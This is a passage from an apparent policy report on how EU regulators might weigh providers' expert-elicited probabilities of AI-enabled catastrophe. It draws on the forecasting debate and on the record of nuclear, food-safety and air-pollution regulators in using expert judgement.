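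Gold prefers warnings without made-up numbers. Forecasters reply that words express the same guess but make it harder to examine. Granger Morgan gives an example in a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. Members of the executive committee of a US environmental agency's science board wrote down what they meant by "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000 among members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". A regulator faces the same ambiguity when a provider reports the word "moderate", as the Code permits.

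Using vague words instead of numbers also loses information. Mellers, Tetlock, Zeckhauser and co-authors (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the categories that verbal expressions of probability usually mark. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information. However, those questions were resolved fairly soon, and the result does not show that anyone can distinguish a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 1% chance.

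Numbers do not guarantee understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of hers. Still, because she gave a number, her listeners could see that they disagreed with her, which they could not have done if she had only called herself optimistic.

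Numerical estimates also make advisers more accountable. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. The first also gives an 80% chance that AI will soon help someone shut down a national power grid, and the second gives 1%. If the grid attack happens, the first adviser's estimate of catastrophe cannot consistently rise above 12.5% (10% divided by 80%), because that adviser already expected the attack. The second adviser's estimate could rise as far as 10% (0.1% divided by 1%). If the advisers had only said "serious" and "negligible", nobody could show that their reactions to the attack were inconsistent.

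Changes in the forecast probability of an unprecedented event can also be useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some commentators had been writing during those weeks that it would not. A government could have used the rise as a warning even if it distrusted every individual figure.

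The Ukraine example only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree that forecasting works for geopolitics. Analysts could compare the Russian build-up with earlier ones, and the question had an answer within three months. For AI, explicit numbers will make it possible to identify poor forecasters of tests and incidents long before poor forecasters of catastrophe.

### Unreliable does not mean low

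A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks whether uncertainty also counts against dismissing the risk, since nobody can call a risk negligible if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is tiny, and the reader asks why policies should not also have to help if it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a claim about probabilities.

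The comment is right that if the provider's 0.5% estimate is worthless, the AI Office has less reason to think the attack is unlikely, and no new reason to rule it out. The regulator must still choose what to do, and leaving the model on sale is one of its choices.

That decision usually implies a judgment about how likely harm is. Suppose withdrawing the model would cost its users €100 million a year, and the attack it might enable would cause €20 billion in damage. If only expected costs matter, keeping the model on sale makes sense as long as it raises the yearly probability of the attack by less than 0.5 percentage points. A regulator who keeps it on sale but refuses to discuss probabilities is still acting as if the increase were below that threshold.

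This reply has limits. If a regulator leaves the model alone because the law gives it no power to act, its decision implies no probability. The calculation also doesn't require a precise estimate, since the regulator only has to judge whether the risk added by the model is above or below 0.5 percentage points. That judgment must be about the added risk rather than the total. If the chance of an attack is 0.5% with the model on sale and 0.4% without it, withdrawing the model removes only 0.1 percentage points.

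Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns governments that restrict people on the basis of high estimates. Under the Code, a company instead offers a low estimate as a reason to keep selling its product, while the public carries the risk. By the principle Narayanan and Kapoor defend, the public is owed reasons it can examine. The likely bias is also in the opposite direction. They suspect that people who worry about AI are drawn to forecasting it and push the numbers up, but a provider has a commercial interest in a panel that answers 0.5% instead of 5%.

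### From extinction to ransomware

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker when applied to a bounded scenario such as ransomware attacks on small firms. Police, insurers and security companies have records of past attacks, the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor accept for car accidents. SaferAI also divides an attack into stages, which provides a partial model of how an attack works, though a far less dependable one than asteroid physics.

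The objection still applies to estimates of how much AI increases the risk. These come from judgement, and SaferAI's human and simulated experts differed widely on them. A provider could reasonably tell the AI Office that its baseline comes partly from data and the increase mostly from opinion, but not present the total as if all of it had the same support.

The objection about track records is much weaker here, because ransomware attacks are frequent and a forecast that they will double can be checked within a year or two. The danger of multiplying by an enormous loss is also smaller. If an estimate of €6 million a year should have been €60 million, the government has made a serious mistake, but it can correct the mistake and will not have reorganised society around the wrong figure.

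The provider's scenario of an attack that kills more than a thousand people falls between ransomware and extinction in severity. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks in about 50 years. The death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. But titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more.

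The terrorism record can support a rough baseline for an attack with a thousand deaths, because the estimate requires almost no extrapolation. The record cannot show how much an AI model would raise that baseline. Even the baseline is uncertain, because the slope of the pattern changed considerably over the 50 years.

### One number for many opinions

Morgan and Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, make broader criticisms that apply to expert probabilities in any field. Morgan, who has run many elicitations and supports the method within limits, argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that elicitation should build on the best available research, and that analysts should use it only when that research is insufficient for a timely decision. It is not a cheap replacement for research. A provider that could test whether its model helps beginners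 in a laboratory should therefore run the test before asking a panel to estimate the result.

In his talk, Morgan also advises against routinely combining experts' answers, especially before entering them into a nonlinear model. Any risk model that multiplies its factors is nonlinear. Suppose one expert gives the two steps of an attack probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a second expert gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each therefore gives the attack a 9% chance of success. Averaging their answers first gives 0.5 for each step and 25% overall, a figure that neither expert accepts. SaferAI avoids this error by using one expert's answers in each run of its simulation.

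Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, objects more strongly to single figures. Like the economist Frank Knight, he uses "risk" only for cases where people can measure the probabilities. In other cases the probabilities are unknown, experts disagree about which outcomes and options matter, or nobody has thought of the outcome. For example, chemists once regarded certain halogenated hydrocarbons as harmless, and nobody listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible risk. An expert panel can miss outcomes in the same way, because it can only give probabilities for the scenarios it is given.

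Stirling's best evidence comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude. A government could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Energy is a mature field with plenty of data, so a single AI risk model with narrow ranges deserves even less confidence than one of these studies.

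Stirling recommends that advisers present several interpretations and state the assumptions behind each. If three experts answer 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the provider would report all three and explain the reasoning behind them. The expert who answered 0.1% might assume that the model's safeguards work, and the one who answered 5% might assume that someone steals the model and removes them. The AI Office could then ask how well the provider protects the model from theft, which it would not know to ask if it saw only the median of 0.5%. Stirling points to the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons and still sets a rate.

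Officials may resist this kind of advice. When Stirling mapped specialists' views on genetically modified crops, British civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use" to policy-makers, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed the results.

An AI Office that receives all three estimates still has to decide how much weight to give the 5% estimate. Stirling wants an accountable person to make that choice openly, instead of having it hidden in an analyst's formula. This does not require the experts to stop giving numbers.

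### Whether every choice implies a probability

Bayesians go further and deny that a decision-maker can do without probabilities. They treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and several well-known theorems support their position. Roughly, if a person's choices under uncertainty obey certain consistency rules, they act as if they assign a probability to each outcome and choose the option with the best average result. On this view, the AI Office already has a probability for the attack and only has to decide whether to state it.

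Stating probabilities makes it easier to check whether an agency's decisions are consistent. An agency might order a €100 million safeguard against one attack and refuse a €10 million safeguard against another, even though both attacks would cause the same damage and both safeguards would be equally effective. It would in effect be treating the first attack as more likely than the second, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The agency may have good reasons, but nobody will ask for them unless someone states the two probabilities.

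Bayesians also doubt that a sharp line separates probabilities based on evidence from those based on judgement. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* points out that even scientists with hard data must judge whether the data are reliable and apply to the case. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, but they would answer that the degree matters, and that an insurer's choice between two sets of drivers cannot produce a hundredfold disagreement.

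The rules of consistency are themselves disputed. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black has a chance of less than one in three. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black has a chance of more than one in three. No single probability fits both choices. Some theorists call this pattern a mistake, and others call it reasonable caution about unknown odds. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* applies the point to elicitation, which assumes that probabilities can capture what experts know, although according to decision theory they may not.

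Even someone who accepts the rules gets little help with the provider's figure, since consistency alone cannot favour the panel's 0.5% over 20%.

### Policies that work across many estimates

A regulator that cannot choose between estimates can look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Stirling mentions one version, minimising regret, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice would have been.

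Suppose this time that withdrawing the model that might enable a €20 billion attack would remove the risk but cost €300 million a year in lost benefits, while extra safeguards would cost €40 million a year and prevent 80% of the attacks. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each policy in millions of euros under three estimates of the attack's probability.

| Policy | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | Largest regret |
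|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model as it is | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 760 |
| Keep it with extra safeguards | 44 | 60 | 240 | 24 |
| Withdraw it | 300 | 300 | 300 | 280 |

Safeguards are the cheapest choice for any probability between 0.25% and 6.5%, so the tenfold disagreement between two of the experts, 0.5% versus 5%, does not change the choice of policy. At 0.1%, safeguards are only slightly worse than doing nothing.

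The method still depends on someone's judgement of which estimates to take seriously. If a fourth expert says 20%, safeguards would cost €840 million under that estimate, €540 million more than withdrawal. The largest regret from withdrawing the model is still €280 million, so withdrawal becomes the recommended policy. A single extreme estimate can therefore change the recommendation, even if everyone else on the panel thinks it absurd. A regulator can exclude the 20% only by judging that it is too improbable to count.

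Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, recommending policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Early-warning systems and whistleblower protections easily meet that standard. RAND, a US research organisation, likewise presents resilience as a hedge against several uncertainties about AI.

But some decisions have no safe middle option. Narayanan and Kapoor say that making powerful models widely available would strengthen society's defences if AI develops like other technologies, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if it does not. They recommend going ahead cautiously while being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if the first scenario is likely enough, or the policy is reversible enough, to justify the danger in the second. Waiting for better evidence also carries risks,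 as *Radical Optionality* notes.

### What better calibration cannot settle

Suppose a panel's probabilities have matched outcomes for decades, even for rare events, and it now gives a 5% chance of a mass-casualty attack but refuses to explain why. The objection that its figure is probably wrong would no longer apply. People accept weather forecasts from models they could never follow, and a long public record gives them a reason that anyone can examine. To that extent, accuracy also makes the panel's figures more legitimate.

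A good forecasting record would be a reason to believe the 5% estimate, but not a reason to make any particular person bear the burden of reducing the risk. If the AI Office responded by forbidding a provider to let people download its model, researchers and small companies would lose access even though they had done nothing wrong. They could accept the 5% completely and still object. Kapoor has argued along these lines in a 2026 essay against "extraordinary" government interventions. According to the commentator Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, Kapoor objects that such measures restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm and bypass the normal processes of government. Neither objection depends on how well calibrated the forecasters are.

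A fair process can also produce a wrong figure. A provider might publish its panel's questions, answers and reasons, and the AI Office might consult everyone affected, but the figure could still be ten times too low. The public would then be exposed to ten times the risk it had agreed to, even though it had a fair chance to challenge the estimate.

The EU legislature has settled part of the question of legitimacy for general-purpose AI, since the AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risks before anyone can prove that the harm will occur. The legislature did not decide how large a chance of a thousand deaths the public should accept in return for a model's benefits. A panel of virologists and security specialists can help estimate the chance of such deaths, but its members have no more authority than anyone else to say whether the public should accept it.

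## How nuclear, food and air-pollution regulators have used expert probabilities

Regulators in other fields have long had to decide how much to trust expert probabilities for harms they have rarely or never seen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the longest record of doing so. That record began badly, with the NRC praising a risk estimate in 1975 and declaring it unreliable just over three years later.

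### A core-melt estimate without core melts

In a core melt, a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material can escape if the containment building also fails. No commercial reactor had had a core melt when the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. Even by 1978, the largest commercial reactors had accumulated only about 300 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a core melt showed only that the probability was below about 1% per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 1 in 20,000, 200 times lower than that bound.

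The study's analysts calculated this figure from the probabilities of individual events. An event tree starts from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to the valves, pumps and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, this path leads to a core melt once in 100,000 years. The analysts added up the frequencies of all the paths to get the total.

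The NRC commissioned an outside review after members of Congress complained about the study. According to the resulting *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the analysts had failure records for some components, either from reactors or from similar equipment elsewhere. For others they used simplified models, and as a last resort they relied on engineers' judgement. The engineers judged individual steps, as SaferAI's experts do, and nobody gave a probability for a core melt as a whole.

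Lewis and colleagues accepted such judgements in principle. They argued that experienced people can be accurate, as in horse racing, where the final betting odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. They worried about very large errors only where nobody had any experience, such as when estimating how likely a reactor's pressure vessel is to burst. They also wanted analysts to identify every subjective probability clearly and define the limits of its validity.

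They criticized the study's treatment of failures with a common cause much more harshly. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire in shared cabling, both will fail about one time in 1,000.

The worst example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which help to shut the reactor down. The analysts made two guesses at the probability that all three would fail. It was one in a trillion if the rods failed independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and one in a million if one rod's failure caused the other two to fail one time in 100. The analysts then took the geometric mean of the two guesses, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have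 been about 500 times higher.

Some relevant data did exist. During a test at a German reactor of US design, operators had found the emergency shutdown system out of order. NRC staff divided this one failure by 659 reactor-years of experience to get a yearly failure rate. Such a fault would typically go unnoticed for about two weeks, which gives a probability of about 6 in 100,000 that the system would fail when needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

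Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the overall core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. The study's analysts had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100. In a reply to the review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. It still agreed that the error range was too narrow, and estimated that it was too narrow by a factor of 13.

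### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

In a response sent to Congress on 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis and colleagues had called a poor description of the contents (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC also said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In a 1975 press release, it had put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

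The Commission told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this kind of calculation. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they considered the criticisms, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. When they compared nuclear risks with other dangers, they had to show the wide range of uncertainty.

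Press coverage omitted this distinction. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the government had found some of its own reassurance about nuclear safety unfounded. In reply to a letter, the NRC said that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for the study.

Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, the core of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. WASH-1400's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

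### Formal panels and earthquakes

The NRC introduced formal expert elicitation in the mid-1980s, while updating WASH-1400. The updated study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), also known as NUREG-1150, assessed five US plants. It used expert panels for questions with little or no operating data, mostly about what happens inside a reactor once fuel starts to melt. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, one panel considered whether heat would rupture a major pipe before the molten core broke through the reactor vessel. An early rupture lowers the pressure, which makes a violent failure of the vessel less likely.

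*Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) recounts that the NRC adopted a more rigorous nine-step process after outside reviewers criticised the first draft of NUREG-1150. Experts could remain anonymous. Sandia National Laboratories recorded that on some other issues the project's own staff served as the panel. The NRC then set up a special committee to review the work again, because it expected the report to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents and had learned from WASH-1400 to seek such a review before relying on the numbers.

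Large earthquakes east of the Rocky Mountains are too rare for the record to show how often strong shaking will hit a given nuclear plant. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to elicit expert estimates for 69 reactor sites, and recommended that the industry run its own study. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, ran the industry study and covered 56 of the same sites. The two studies used essentially the same data but reached significantly different results. According to Kotra and colleagues, a later review attributed the difference mainly to how each study had combined its experts' answers.

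The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the industry's institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a common procedure. SSHAC defined four levels of study, so that the effort could match the importance of the question and the amount of disagreement:

- Level 1: a small team reviews the literature and existing data.
- Level 2: the team also contacts specialists who have proposed competing models.
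- Level 3: the team brings these specialists together in workshops, where they defend and challenge the models.
- Level 4: a facilitator works with a panel of experts, each of whom weighs all the models and gives a separate estimate.

SSHAC distinguished proponents, who argue for a model, from evaluators, who must weigh every credible model, including those they dislike. The aim at every study level is to represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold, so an estimate should not depend on whom the organisers invited. SSHAC also wanted outside reviewers to follow a large study while it was running. Reviewers who see only the final report cannot correct a badly framed question before the experts answer it.

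### When judgement may stand in for data

The US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and had to predict how the repository would behave over thousands of years, far longer than any experiment could run. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already criticised two of the department's expert elicitations, and worried that it would rely on experts to avoid collecting data.

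Kotra and colleagues, writing for the NRC staff, advise an applicant to consider formal elicitation in four situations:

- the applicant cannot reasonably obtain data or carry out the analysis;
- the uncertainties are large and matter to compliance;
- more than one model fits the data;
- someone must judge whether a simplified calculation is cautious enough.

The regulators do not accept elicitation as a substitute for data that the applicant could reasonably obtain. What is reasonable depends partly on cost and time, so the rule leaves room for argument, but the applicant must still explain why it relied on expert judgment instead of collecting more data, for example by drilling another borehole.

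The guidance also calls for experts who represent a wide range of views, agree to be named alongside their judgements, and disclose their conflicts of interest. Because few people knew the subject, Kotra and colleagues did not want to exclude the Department of Energy's own staff and contractors. The department may use them, but it should balance the panel and record every conflict. The applicant may combine the experts' answers, but it must submit each expert's judgement and reasons, and show what difference an outlying view would make. If new information could change the experts' minds, the applicant must re-examine the results.

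Under this guidance, a visibly flawed process weakens the applicant's case, but a good one does not guarantee acceptance. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects (1996), part of a state government that opposed the repository, found the draft generally responsive to its concerns. *The use of probability elicitation in the high-level nuclear waste regulation program* describes a trial elicitation that the NRC had run on future conditions at the site to prepare to review the department's.

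In 1996 a panel of ten specialists estimated the chance that volcanic activity would break through the repository. Their combined average was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90% range from roughly 0.05 to 5 in 100 million. Later regulations let the department ignore events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year. The average was just above that threshold, so the department had to model what an eruption would do. The panel's range extended well to both sides of the threshold, but because relying on the average led to more analysis, an overestimate would only have caused unnecessary work, while an underestimate could have led the department to ignore a real danger. The government halted the project before the NRC decided on a licence, so no licensing board ruled on the department's elicited figures.

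### Risk-informed, not risk-based

The NRC has since given risk calculations a large but limited role. In a 1999 white paper, it declined to endorse risk-based regulation, in which officials decide on the numerical result alone. It defined risk-informed regulation as using that result together with engineering analysis, judgement and the plant's performance history.

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) explains how to use such assessments when a plant's owner wants to change the terms of its licence. The main measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of serious core-damage events per reactor-year.

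| Calculated increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, even without a figure for the plant's total frequency |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The corresponding limits for large, early releases of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The guide describes the boundaries as deliberately blurred, because the calculations are too approximate to settle a close case. NRC staff and managers examine a request more closely the nearer its result is to a boundary.

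Suppose a nuclear plant's owner wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs. The plant's core-damage frequency is 4 in 100,000 per year, and the change would add 3 in a million. At these levels, the NRC can consider the request, but the owner must also show that the plant keeps its defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. If the owner planned to compensate for the missing generator with written instructions to staff, the NRC could find that the plant relied too heavily on people following a procedure, whatever the calculated risk.

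The owner must also preserve safety margins. The plant must still meet engineering codes and standards, or alternatives, that the NRC has approved. It must also stay within the limits set by the safety analysis in its licence, or within revised limits that leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data. The Code's safety margin has a similar purpose, but it applies to acceptance criteria that the provider sets. Finally, the owner must monitor the plant after the change, which can reveal a wrong assumption before it causes an accident.

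The NRC says it does not rely on the numbers alone because risk models leave out dangers that nobody has analysed, analysts still have no method for calculating how a badly run organisation affects a plant's risk, and new safety problems continue to appear even in a mature industry. Critics think the models omit known problems too. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that plant studies treat pressure vessels as unable to fail and assume that workers make fewer mistakes than experience shows. If so, the additional layers are compensating for errors that the stated uncertainty does not include.

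### Predictions and the accident record

US commercial reactors have now operated for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. At the WASH-1400 rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts would be 0.25, and the chance of at least one would be about 22%. The record neither refutes nor confirms the estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

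The worldwide record looks worse for the WASH-1400 estimate, but how much worse depends on whether one counts accidents or melted reactors. In about 20,000 reactor-years there have been three major accidents with core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At the WASH-1400 rate one would expect a single accident, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the count of melted reactors is five. If melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%, but the three at Fukushima were linked because one tsunami disabled the power supplies of all three reactors. WASH-1400 also analysed US designs, and Chernobyl's was very different.

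Core melts are rare, and testing an estimate against them takes a long time, so the NRC also studies precursors, events in which part of an accident sequence occurred. Its analysts enter the failures into a risk model and calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed. If a plant loses both backup generators for a month, for example, they might calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the core would have been damaged. Ten such events add up to 0.01 expected core-damage accidents, even if no core was damaged.

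The first large study of this kind covered 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 reports from plant operators, examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors, of which they judged 52 significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, followed by the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which burned through cables serving several safety systems. The study estimated the rate of severe core damage in that period at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the WASH-1400 figure.

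The industry argued that the estimate was far too high, and Three Mile Island alone accounted for much of it. Precursor estimates also depend on a model of the barriers that did not fail. They are still much better evidence than a count of accidents, because analysts can learn from 169 events which systems fail together. NRC inspectors and analysts can also check most of a precursor's details, because operators must report such events and the plant can still be examined.

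### Plant pests and the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) issued guidance in 2014 on eliciting expert knowledge. Under this guidance, one group frames the question and another runs the elicitation. The guidance describes three procedures: Cooke's model, a form of Delphi for experts who cannot meet, and the Sheffield method. In the Sheffield method, experts first answer alone and then meet to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing their discussion.

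EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty requires every scientific assessment to identify its sources of uncertainty and describe their combined effect on the conclusion, preferably as a probability or range of probabilities. It also defines common terms numerically. For example, "likely" means 66% to 90%, and "extremely unlikely" means 1% to 5%. If assessors cannot put a probability on something, they should say so and avoid words that imply one. An AI provider following these rules could call an attack "unlikely" only if it meant a probability of 10% to 33%.

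EFSA's opinions on imported plants rely on figures elicited from experts. EU law provisionally bans certain "high-risk" plants until a country that wants to export them has supplied a dossier and EFSA has assessed it. In 2020 EFSA's plant-health panel assessed black locust trees from Israel. For each relevant pest, experts estimated how many plants in 10,000 would arrive free of it after the exporter's precautions, and gave a range with 95% certainty. The European Commission later allowed the trees in, subject to conditions.

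The figures are easier to act on than a probability of catastrophe. If experts are 95% certain that at least 9,900 plants in 10,000 are clean, a shipment of 50,000 should contain no more than 500 infested plants. Border inspectors can check samples, and the Commission can restore the ban if they find a higher rate of infestation. The exporter supplies evidence, but EFSA's panel chooses the questions and makes the judgement. Officials at the Commission, not the experts, then decide how much risk to accept.

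### Fine particles and mortality

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used expert elicitation for a harm that already had plenty of data. Epidemiologists had followed large groups of Americans for years and found higher death rates in cities with more fine-particle pollution. The largest study implied that cutting the long-term concentration by one microgram per cubic metre would reduce adult deaths by about 0.6%, while a study of six cities implied about 1.6%. The usual statistical error ranges covered only chance variation within each study, not the possibility that particles weren't the cause or that the people studied differed from the rest of the population.

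In 2002 the US National Research Council urged the EPA to use experts to describe this wider uncertainty. After a pilot with five people, the agency's contractor interviewed 12 leading specialists in 2006. Each gave a probability distribution for the percentage by which the same one-microgram reduction would lower adult deaths. Most of their median estimates lay between 0.7% and 1.6%, or 7,000 to 16,000 fewer deaths a year in a population with a million adult deaths annually.

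The 12 experts also estimated the probability that the link was causal. Ten put it at 90% or more, one at 70% and one at 35%. Neither a published error range nor an average of the 12 answers would have shown this disagreement. The contractor kept the 12 distributions separate.

The EPA used the experts' distributions that year in its analysis of a tighter limit on daily particle levels. It estimated from the largest epidemiological study that the new limit would prevent about 2,500 deaths a year by 2020. Estimates based on the experts ranged from about 1,200 to 13,000, depending on whose distribution the EPA used. The corresponding benefits ranged from roughly $9 billion to $75 billion a year, against costs of about $5 billion, so benefits exceeded costs under every expert's distribution.

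The elicited figures did not determine the limit, because US law forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets such standards. In later analyses the agency based its main estimates on epidemiological studies and used the experts' results to illustrate the uncertainty. This was sensible, because the panel had judged how far the studies already in use could be trusted and had not supplied independent evidence. Several of its members had worked on those studies.

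### Which conditions hold for AI

None of these regulators based a decision solely on an expert panel's probability. They gave it weight when the system changed slowly, analysts knew the main ways it could fail, and there was data on many of its parts. They also wanted experts who did not simply speak for the applicant, and they could check or repeat the work. AI partly meets some of these conditions.

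The comparison between reactors and AI is weakest on stability. A reactor may run for decades, and its owner needs approval for important changes, so analysts can update an existing risk model. AI developers replace their models within months. Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem with new kinds of reactor, which have little operating history. It is milder because designers can specify how a new reactor should behave, and the laws of heat and pressure stay the same. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still supports calculating these reactors' risks, and in August 2026 it issued a guide for trial use, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*.

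The nuclear record gives the least support to a figure such as the provider's 0.5% when the risk comes from deliberate attack. WASH-1400 left sabotage out of its calculation, and the NRC still does not ask plant owners to estimate how likely an attack is. Instead, it defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers and weapons that a plant must be able to defeat, and tests the guards with mock attacks. Nuclear regulators have therefore used expert probabilities for corrosion, earthquakes and molten fuel, but have avoided them for terrorism, the risk most like AI misuse. An AI regulator could do the same by specifying a capable attacker and requiring the provider to show that its safeguards stop that attacker.

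Knowledge of how AI systems fail varies by scenario. Investigators have reconstructed many ransomware attacks, which SaferAI can divide into familiar stages, but analysts have only a few loss-of-control incidents from which to work out possible paths. Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are inadequate, analysts should still map the accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, but should not be pressed to quantify what they cannot. A provider could follow this advice for loss of control by reporting the paths it has found and perhaps an upper limit on their probability. Measure 3.4 of the Code would allow it to include a qualitative estimate as well.

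Providers can do more to supply data on the parts than to meet any other condition. Morgan advises running a laboratory trial, if one is feasible, before asking a panel to estimate its result, and the rule that Kotra and colleagues set for Yucca Mountain supports this advice. The panel would then estimate only what no trial can measure, such as how many groups would try to make a weapon. The panel's contribution would be smaller and easier to see, though it might still dominate the total.

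Expert panels on AI risk could be independent of the provider, but by default they are not. EFSA and the EPA organised their own elicitations or paid a contractor to run them. Under the Code, the provider chooses the experts, writes the questions and benefits from low estimates. Yucca Mountain is the closest precedent, since the applicant there also ran its own panels. AI has the same shortage of experts without ties to the industry, so banning all conflicted experts would probably exclude people whose knowledge the panel needs. It would be more practical to disclose the experts' names and conflicts to the regulator, even when the names should not be public, as with biological-weapons specialists.

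The NRC took decades to build the ability to repeat an analysis. It now maintains its own risk models for every operating US plant, so it can check an owner's result against its own. It discovered how much the method of combining experts' judgements mattered for earthquake estimates only because two organisations had studied the same sites. An AI regulator could start in the same way, by commissioning a second panel for one or two scenarios and giving it the provider's evidence.

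Until AI meets more of these conditions, comparisons between safety measures are easier to defend than estimates of total risk, as the NRC decided about reactors in 1979. Suppose a panel estimates that better protection against theft of the model would cut the yearly probability of an attack from 0.5% to 0.2%, while a stricter filter on its answers would cut it only to 0.4%. If the panel has underestimated all three figures by a factor of ten, protection against theft is still the better choice. But the current risk would then be 5% a year instead of 0.5%, which might change whether the AI Office tolerates it.

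## How an estimate becomes a decision that a risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the provider first decides whether a 0.5% yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is tolerable, and the AI Office then examines that decision. In some other industries, the regulator sets the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The Code has no equivalent limit, but Measures 4.1 and 4.2 specify how providers should set their own standard and what they should do when a model fails it.

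### Measures 4.1 and 4.2, step by step

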